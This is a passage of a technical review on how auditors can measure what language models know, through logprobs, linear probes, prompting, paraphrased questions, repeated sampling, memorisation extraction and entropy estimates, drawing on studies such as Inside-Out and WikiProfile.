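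Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES to every grid question. Its written answers were therefore identical for the logic problems, the short paths and the long paths, although the causes differed. An auditor with logprobs could have distinguished the logic problems from the long paths, but would have needed the weights to find that the activations held more information about the short paths than the logits did.

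One failure doesn't fit the table. When the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" if it wasn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but backwards. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, though an auditor who noticed it could reverse the answers.

### Right answers that a model never writes

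*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of loss in a model's memory for facts. It tested the instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked, for example, who somebody is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician.

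Because a single written answer can vary, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well some scoring method $S$ ranks the possible answers to a question. They pair every right answer $a$ with every wrong but plausible answer $\tilde a$, and count how often the right one scores higher:

$$K_q(S)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means the method ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A question can have several right answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City."

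An external scoring method can use only token probabilities. The researchers tried the probability of writing the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and a method called P(True). For P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the reply that meant "correct". Their internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations after it had read the question and answer. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed any that could have given away facts in the test.

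Asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma usually answered BMW. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Six of the candidate answers had these scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
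| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

P(True) is above 0.9 for both right answers and two of the wrong ones, so Gemma's written answers would have marked all four as correct. The linear probe's only advantage is that it ranks both right answers first. Neither scores above 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every answer on the list.

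For all three models and all four kinds of question, the linear probe ranked answers better than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, for example the difference between scores of 0.5 and 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

Most of the candidates came from sampling each model 1,000 times per question at a temperature of 1. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. On 9% of all questions, the linear probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a modest probability can still be missing from a sample, so the researchers made a second count of only the cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability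 below 1%, which lowered the figure to 7.2%.

Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. For the questions about spouses, the published totals average more than 200 candidates per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. A more serious concern is that the added answer was the only candidate that didn't come from the model. The linear probe had learned to separate a model's correct first choice from wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, and its scores might partly reflect whether an answer looks like a real, well-known name. Scoring each answer without its question would test for this, much as removing the premises did in the logic study.

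Even at face value, the 9% describes knowledge that an examiner with an answer key can confirm but that anyone else would find much harder to use. When the models picked their most likely token at every step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. When the linear probe chose from the 1,000 samples, that rose to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the right answer to the list. Someone who stole the weights to learn these facts would have nobody to add the right answers.

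### Why the two results differ

Villuri and colleagues conclude that logprobs recover nearly everything at the sizes they tested, while Gekhman and colleagues find that a large gap remains. They disagree partly because they measure different steps. The large gap in the logic study is between the written answer and the margin. Gekhman and colleagues start from the token probabilities, and a general leaning towards YES doesn't affect their measure, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the order. Their 40% is therefore best compared with the logic study's gap between the margin and the linear probe, which is about 9% in relative terms for Qwen3-0.6B and 1% for the 8B model.

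Model size doesn't account for the rest, since both studies include a model with 8 billion parameters. Task difficulty probably explains more. When the margin already has an AUC of 0.98, even a perfect linear probe can improve on it by only 2%. On the short grid paths, where Qwen3-0.6B had only part of the answer, the linear probe's lead was 20%, more than the 14% for Llama on facts. The fact questions were also hard, and the models got only about a fifth of them right on the first attempt. They also depended on memory, whereas the prompts for the logic and grid problems contained all the necessary information.

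The choice of external method may also have widened the gap. Gekhman and colleagues calculated P(True) from two tokens, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so ranking answers by P(True) is the same as ranking them by the margin between those tokens. In the logic study, arbitrary letters inverted the 4B model's margins. The effect can't have been that extreme with the facts, because P(True) beat the other external methods, but asking for YES or NO might have ranked the answers better. Hidden knowledge in their sense requires an internal method that beats every possible external one, but they tried only three. The 40% gap could shrink with a better question or grow with a better classifier.

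Villuri and colleagues also warn against making such comparisons with freely written answers. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a linear probe on the activations. Under the stricter marking, the AUC for the 4B model was 0.947 with the visible features and 0.818 with the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which any reader could spot. This criticism applies less to *Inside-Out*, where the answers are short names and are compared only with other answers to the same question.

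*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) also found that linear probes could recover correct answers that Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B failed to choose. But it compared the probes with the options the models picked. A model that favours option A for no good reason would show such a gap, and adjusting its token probabilities might close it. For grammar, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a sentence's probability to a linear probe hardly improved it, so the activations already contained most of the useful information in that probability.

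The two main results are compatible if the amount of information that logprobs miss depends on the task. When a small model can work out the answer from its prompt, logprobs give an auditor nearly as much information as a linear probe would. When the model has to recall an obscure fact, logprobs can miss a substantial part of that information, though how much is uncertain until someone tests more ways of asking.

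### Asking for a judgment instead of measuring it

An outsider who can't see a model's token probabilities often has to ask the model to judge a sentence or a claim. Linguists have compared this with measuring the probabilities directly for several years. To find out whether a model has learned that "the keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tried both methods on three Flan-T5 models from Google, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families.

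Hu and Levy tested models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. In one test, the models had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". Measuring token probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case, and the less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less its answers agreed with the direct measurement. The models also judged grammar better when they saw two sentences side by side than one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on such questions isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for user-chosen tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so later researchers couldn't repeat the direct measurements on that model.

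Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found much the same with three open-weight models of 7 billion parameters. They used pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where people find the first sentence more plausible. The more plausible sentence had the higher probability in 71% to 82% of these pairs, depending on the model. Two of the models, Falcon and MPT, did no better than chance with any of the prompts.

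The third model, Mistral, did better or worse depending on the question. For its instruction-tuned version, the sentence probabilities were right 73% of the time. When asked which of two sentences was more plausible, the model was right 84% of the time. When asked whether a single sentence was plausible, it scored 46% on a test that required a right answer for both sentences in the pair. Chance on that test is 25%, but a model that always answers Yes scores zero, however well its margins rank the sentences. A low score could therefore come from the same kind of offset as Qwen3-0.6B's.

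Nearly all of these comparisons used token probabilities for the prompted answers too. The researchers checked whether "Yes" was more likely than "No", or "1" than "2", instead of having the model write a reply. Their results therefore measure the information lost by asking for a judgment. An outsider with text-only access faces this loss and may lose more when the probabilities are reduced to a single word.

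Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested grammar in 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Measuring token probabilities directly was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while prompting was more accurate for models of 70 billion or more. The closed flagship models are all recent and probably large, so Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods is a poor guide to them, at least for grammar.

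Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found the same reversal in some smaller but newer models. The test used sentences whose truth depends on emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on 282 such pairs. Sentence probabilities were more accurate than prompts in the smallest models. In the larger Gemma 4 models, prompting the model to choose the better sentence was much more accurate, and the 31-billion-parameter version got up to 95.3% right.

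Yes-or-no questions about single sentences were the weakest method, even though Pasternak counted a pair as correct whenever the margin was higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. A general leaning towards Yes can't affect that score, so the threshold offset isn't the only problem with these questions. Small models can also rank the sentences poorly.

Pasternak suggests that sentence probabilities did worse than choosing between two sentences because models rarely write words in capitals or bold without a reason. Both sentences in a pair are then improbable, and the small difference that depends on meaning is hard to detect. When Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols instead, which are rarer still, choosing clearly beat the probabilities in twelve cases, up from five. An auditor could have the same trouble with false or offensive statements, because post-training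 makes a model unlikely to write them regardless of what it knows about them. Pasternak proposes testing both kinds of statement.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) may be a further exception. It looks at inferences such as the step from "some of the students passed" to "not all of them did", and prompts scored higher than direct probabilities for nearly every model. But the study counts TRUE as the correct response to every item, so a model that always answered TRUE would get full marks. The prompts' higher scores may therefore reflect a leaning towards TRUE.

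The most useful lesson from these experiments for outsiders with text-only access is to present two candidate answers together and ask the model to choose. Repeating the question with the order reversed shows whether the choice depends on the answer or its position. This method did well in the larger open-weight models, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with direct measurement on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no logprobs.

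An outsider can't get the missing probabilities by asking the model for them, either. Song and colleagues found that prompted answers agreed only weakly with direct measurements, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although both methods were accurate overall. A model's prompted answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The models had no special training in reporting their own probabilities, and a larger closed model might do better, but on this evidence a model's description of how likely it is to give an answer can't replace the logprob.

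## Facts that are stored but not recalled

An outsider with text-only access can still ask about the same fact in several ways. The pattern of right and wrong answers can show whether a model lacks the fact or only fails to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a large test on this idea in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored and a lost key is one it stored but can't recall when asked. The test needs neither weights nor logprobs, so they could run it on closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family.

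### Ten questions about each fact

The WikiProfile test covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the facts and write ten questions about each. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's pre-training data. One gives the model the article up to the word "bassist" and has it continue the text. The other gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. Four more questions omit the article. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded as a person might type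 it. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the four without the article.

Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without reasoning before the answer, which the study calls thinking. That produced about 4.5 million answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. A question's grade is the share of right answers among the $c_q$ right and $i_q$ wrong ones:

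$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

Write $\mathcal E_f$ for the two article questions about a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ for the four questions without the article. A model encodes the fact if it passes at least one question in $\mathcal E_f$, and knows it if it passes every question in $Q_f$:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \max_{q\in\mathcal E_f} g(q)>0.5\qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \min_{q\in Q_f} g(q)>0.5$$

Multiple-choice answers count towards neither. The models had to answer the article questions without thinking, to separate stored facts from derived ones.

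Take the fact that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Calderon and colleagues would put it in one of five profiles:

| Profile | Names the Boardwalk when given the article | Passes all four questions at once | Passes all four after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
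| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

A model has a recall failure if it finishes the article's sentence correctly but can't answer a direct question about the fact in at least one direction. It might name the wrong venue when asked where Oasis played their first show, or name the Boardwalk but be unable to say which famous band played its first show there. With thinking, a model might first write out what it recalls about the band's early days in Manchester, which may then lead it to the club's name. A model that never stored the fact could also make a correct educated guess by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there where new bands played.

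### What the models failed to recall

Calderon and colleagues report these shares of all the facts, in per cent, for six of the models:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
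| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and with thinking they failed to recall 11% and 12%. In an ordinary quiz, all of these would have counted as facts missing from the model. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.2 encoded fewer facts than GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 recalled more facts directly than either.

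The 1B version of Gemma 3 directly recalled about 6% of the facts it encoded and the 27B version recalled 47%, so by this measure recall improved a great deal with size. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma 3 models that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. Recall failures did rise from 13% to 32% of all facts between the two versions, but the larger model also had far more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

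Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. A plain question is therefore more likely to miss stored knowledge about obscure subjects, which auditors often care about. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the hidden knowledge that linear probes find in activations may also be stored but not directly recalled, and that the right context could bring it out in text.

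Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both questions in Wikipedia's direction for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and one explanation is that models learn a fact in only one direction. But the disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as the difference between recall, retrieving a fact without outside cues, and recognition, picking it out from a list. If a model can recognise the band from the bassist, it must have some link between them in that direction.

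Elimination may explain part of this result. In the Love and Money example, the reversed question has four options, including Friends Again, but the question says that three of the musicians had left that group. A model that eliminates this option has a 33% chance of guessing correctly instead of 25%. A preference for one position doesn't explain the result, because Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared twice in each position.

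### Why thinking helps

Thinking let models trained to reason recall between 40% and 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't recall directly, depending on the model. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced the gap between popular and rare facts from 21.4 points to 12.5, and for GPT-5 it reduced the gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. This is surprising because remembering a simple fact, such as a bassist's name, doesn't require a chain of reasoning.

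Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and most of the other models trained to reason more consistent. This suggests that thinking doesn't just vary these models' answers so that the right one turns up more often by luck. If that were all it did, a model should be more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Three of the Gemma 3 models, which had been prompted to reason step by step, did show that pattern.

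A model might also use thinking to infer the answer from other facts. If so, thinking should also help with facts the model hadn't encoded, but it recovered fewer than 20% of those. Calderon and colleagues admit that this doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which let a user switch reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, each model answered more of the questions correctly at least once. The benefit was no larger for questions labelled as needing several steps than for simple ones, though there were few multi-step questions.

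In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised the model's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. A single "Let me think." helped less, so part of the benefit must come from the extra computation the model does when it processes more tokens. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then fell.

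The content of the reasoning matters too. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the tenth king of Nepal as Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues removed the statement that identified the tenth king from this list and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It answered Birendra again, whereas filler of the same length led it to name the seventh king. They call this factual priming. Across both sets of questions, facts from the model's own reasoning helped more than filler, even when the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the right answer.

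Priming can also mislead a model, because the model may recall false facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains some of the difference. But a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

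An auditor can try to imitate priming by explicitly asking a model to write down related facts before it answers. This may be worth doing even if the provider hides the model's reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that, by default, the models don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts. They also found that further training with rewards for correct answers could improve this reasoning.

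### How much of the gap is real

The 95% to 98% figure depends on the assumption that a model that completes the article has stored the missing fact. But the passage before the gap had a median length of 100 words, and some passages may give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues relied on Gemini to reject facts that were easy to guess. One example in their question-writing instructions describes an American football tackle, names Roy Williams as the player most associated with it, and asks what the press calls the rule against it ("The Roy Williams Rule"). Another example, which they label challenging, describes a refurbished stadium in Athens that hosted the ceremonies of the first modern Olympics.

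They kept such examples out of the final test, so these show only how strict the screening was. If a passage let the model guess a fact, the model would seem to have stored it. If the model then missed the plain question, which lacks the clue, the miss would look like a recall failure.

An auditor could check for guessing by showing the passages to a model that can't have seen the facts and subtracting its score. Gemma 3 1B offers a rough comparison. It was scored as encoding 14.3% of the facts, and it had surely stored some of those, so it guessed at most 14.3%. Larger models guess better, so this isn't an upper limit on how much GPT-5 could guess.

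Manual checks wouldn't have found many of these cases either. The researchers looked at 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 with faulty questions. They also examined 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong. Checking failures is a good way to find unfair questions, but it tends to miss passages that give away the answer, because those passages help models answer correctly.

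The scoring rule also widens the gap between encoding and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to be counted as encoding a fact but all four to be counted as knowing it. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each question, with or without the article, and the results were independent, it would be counted as encoding $1-0.2^2$, or 96%, of the facts but knowing only $0.8^4$, or 41%. The study would report a large recall problem even though the article made no difference. Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

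GPT-5's recall rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under the four-question rule, it recalled about 65% of its encoded facts and failed to recall the other 35% directly. If Calderon and colleagues had used only the two questions in Wikipedia's direction, the failures would have fallen to 17%. Both article questions ask for Paterson and neither asks for the band, so a model can count as encoding the fact without showing that it could produce the band's name. The four-question rule makes sense for measuring how robust a model's knowledge is, but it exaggerates the failure for an auditor who wants to know whether a customer could get one particular answer.

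When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of the facts still required thinking. Borderline grades are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the difference between "any" and "all" remains.

Wikipedia is also an unusually favourable source. Developers are likely to include it in their training data, and even its least-viewed articles are more prominent than a private medical record or a technical manual. The study warns that its findings may not carry over to other texts. A separate study found that GPT-4.1 answered only 38.3% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, an older version of the difficult question set. WikiProfile cannot show how many of the remaining facts the model had stored.

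The article questions require the original text, so an auditor can use them to check whether a model has memorised a known document but not to discover what else it has memorised. They also require a model that can answer without thinking, which rules out GPT-6 Astra. When both requirements are met, price shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since a full WikiProfile test of a leading model costs about $500.

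### Rewording the question

In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared close-to-Wikipedia wording with everyday wording in 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models with and without thinking. They found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. An auditor might conclude that one wording is enough.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical test sets, automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and 13 models answered the rest. Human reviewers of about 1,250 question pairs agreed 92% to 98% of the time that both versions had the same meaning.

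Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly and averaged 37.4% across all the wordings. But for 29.7% of the questions, its answers to different wordings received different grades, and the average hid this because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The tests in WikiProfile compared overall success rates, so they could have missed such changes. WikiProfile's grades are probably also steadier, since each combines eight answers, whereas Faghih and colleagues took one answer per wording with random sampling turned off.

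Some of these changes don't involve a right answer. Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another counts as inconsistent. The small model Qwen3-1.7B got about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, yet its grades varied on 47% of them. Most of that variation must have been between wrong answers and no answer. Such variation is evidence of unstable behaviour, but not of knowledge that a better question would bring out.

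### Right answers that overstate what a model knows

Faghih and colleagues estimate how much a model could know by counting the questions it answers correctly in at least one wording. They call this score $A_{\text{any}}$ and contrast it with $A_{\text{strict}}$, which counts only the questions it gets right in every wording. In some cases $A_{\text{any}}$ was about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original questions, and they interpret the difference as knowledge the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve.

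Some of that difference could be luck. Suppose a question has five plausible answers and a model picks one at random for each of ten wordings. It has a $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of being right at least once, so it would score 89% on $A_{\text{any}}$ without knowing anything. The score also rises with every wording the auditor adds. Calderon and colleagues' requirement of more than half of eight answers is much harder to meet by luck. If all eight answers are clearly right or wrong, the same random guesser would pass a question only about 1% of the time. But neither method protects against a consistent guess. A model that always names the most famous club in Manchester will pass whenever that is the right answer.

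Guesses succeed less often when a question has many possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore left questions about professions out of one of their two question sets, because a model can simply guess a common profession.

Techniques for eliciting knowledge can also raise the number of right answers by making a model guess more. Faghih and colleagues asked models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of the seven models they tested got more questions right. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined fewer questions. It got about one in ten of the extra questions it attempted right.

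A question can also give away too much of its answer. Calderon and colleagues asked which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, naming the director because several films might have premiered there. A model that knows only one of her films can answer "There's Still Tomorrow" without knowing anything about the festival. They used Gemini to check that the direct and reversed questions formed a valid pair and weren't trivial, and removed 31.5% of the facts at that stage, but clues like this one are hard to avoid if a question is to have a single answer.

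Lenient grading has a similar effect. When asked how many iPhone 11s Apple had sold by March 2022, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Approximately 160 million units", while the answer key gave 159.2 million. The Gemini grader accepted this, but a GPT-5 grader rejected it. Calderon and colleagues sided with the Gemini grader, which is reasonable for a general quiz but might not be for a dose or a measurement. The two graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. This shows that they applied the researchers' standard in much the same way, but it is weak evidence that the standard was strict enough.

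WikiProfile's formula also leaves out partly right answers and evasions. If a model gives three right answers, one wrong one, two partly right ones and two evasions, its grade is 0.75 and it passes, although only three of its eight answers were right. Partly right answers and evasions made up under 5% of answers in WikiProfile, so the rule probably changed little there. It would matter much more for a model that often declines to answer. In Faghih and colleagues' test of self-paraphrasing, GPT-4o declined 53.6% of the original questions. It got 20.9% of all the questions right, but 45% of those it attempted.

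## Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling

An outsider who can't see token probabilities can still estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This works well for common answers but soon becomes too expensive for rare ones, which include facts the model seldom recalls and facts its developer has trained it to withhold.

### Counting answers

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and suppose that the answer appears $h$ times in $n$ samples. The estimate and its standard error are

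$$\hat p=\frac{h}{n}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Canberra has a 38% chance at a temperature of 1, so estimating that probability from 100 samples gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an auditor would usually get an estimate between 28% and 48%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 2,400 samples.

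If an answer is rare, an error of one percentage point could be larger than its probability, so the relative error matters more. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of times the answer appears. Measuring a probability to within 10% therefore takes about 100 appearances, or about 100,000 samples if the answer comes up once in a thousand.

These formulas assume independent samples from an unchanging model. Each request should start a new conversation, because a model with its earlier answers in context may repeat or avoid them. The estimate also applies only to the sampling settings used. At a temperature near zero, a thousand samples give no more information than one, and top_k or top_p can rule out some answers.

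### When an answer never appears

If an answer has probability $p$, the chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run of misses would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who asks 1,000 times and never sees the answer can conclude that its probability is below 0.3%, so its surprisal is above 8.4 bits, but the samples don't show how far above. An answer with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from 37% of such sets of 1,000 samples, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion would be missing from almost all of them. The 1,000 failed attempts in *Inside-Out* would have left the same doubt without access to the models' weights. Raising the bound by one bit takes twice as many samples, so even a million misses only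 raise it to 18.3 bits.

| Probability of the answer | Surprisal | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Samples to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 29 | 900 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 2,995 | about 100,000 |
| 30 tokens at 0.5 each | 30 bits | 3.2 billion | 107 billion |

The last row describes a 30-token sentence in which the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5. The model predicts the sentence very well, but the probability of the whole string is $0.5^{30}$, or about $9\times10^{-10}$. An auditor would need about three billion samples to be reasonably sure of seeing it once. An auditor who can choose which tokens to score needs only one request, and can then add up the 30 logprobs of −0.69 to get −20.8, which is 30 bits.

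An auditor who can prefill the reply can estimate a sentence's probability with less sampling, even without logprobs. For each token in a 30-token sentence, they prefill the text before it, sample the next token 100 times, and record how often that token appears. Multiplying the 30 frequencies estimates the probability of the whole sentence with a standard error of about 0.8 bits, using 3,000 very short samples. But several of the newest closed models reject prefills, and the auditor has to know the sentence already.

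### Memorised text

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, applied this arithmetic to training data. The usual test for memorisation gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training document, picks the likeliest token at every step, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match the original. Hayes and colleagues asked instead how many random samples someone would need for a given chance $c$ of at least one exact match. If $p_z$ is the probability of an exact match in one sample, then

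$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

Their models were open-weight, so they could calculate $p_z$ from the token probabilities without generating any samples. They checked this calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed success rates matched the predicted ones.

In one passage, Pythia 12B's most likely tokens matched the original for 36 tokens. The next correct token ranked second, so the usual test, which always uses the most likely token, produced a different one, and the output never returned to the original text. Random sampling reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so someone would need about six attempts on average to extract it, or 17 for a 95% chance.

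Of 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, the usual test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited sampling, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. They could go no higher because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which makes some passages impossible to produce.

With so many attempts, a model might also produce a passage it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues tested this with spam emails from outside the training data. Even with 500,000 samples, only 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron examples. Chance matches are therefore a small part of the result, at least for strings of 50 tokens, though they are much more likely for one-word answers.

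The usual test can also exaggerate the risk from a user who makes only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, a user who wanted a 99.9% chance of extracting each passage would need more than 169 samples to extract as many passages as the usual test does. Repeated sampling can also change how models rank. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the usual test, but less under repeated sampling.

An auditor of a closed model can copy the sampling but usually not the shortcut, which requires probabilities for user-chosen tokens.

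### Why entropy estimates come out too low

Sometimes an auditor wants to know how uncertain a model is overall, and not how likely one answer is. The standard measure is entropy, the average surprisal of the model's own answers:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

The obvious estimate replaces each probability with the observed frequency. With few samples, this tends to come out too low, because answers that haven't appeared yet count for nothing. Suppose a model gives 16 answers equal probability, so the entropy is 4 bits. Ten samples can contain at most ten different answers, which limits the estimate to 3.3 bits, and on average it is only 2.8. For larger samples and $K$ possible answers, the shortfall is about

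$$\frac{K-1}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With 100 samples it falls to about 0.1 bits. Averaging over many questions reduces random error but leaves this shortfall in place.

Different wordings of the same answer cause an error in the opposite direction. A model might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" in three replies. A program that compares the strings would count three different answers and report uncertainty where there is none. Researchers therefore group replies by meaning before they calculate entropy, and they call the result semantic entropy. The usual method groups two replies together if each implies the other. This grouping can be wrong, and the right grouping may depend on the question, since "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are the same answer to some questions but not to others.

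Sampling has an advantage over logprobs when an answer can be worded in many ways. Counting replies grouped by meaning combines all the wordings, while a reply's logprobs give the probability of only one exact wording.

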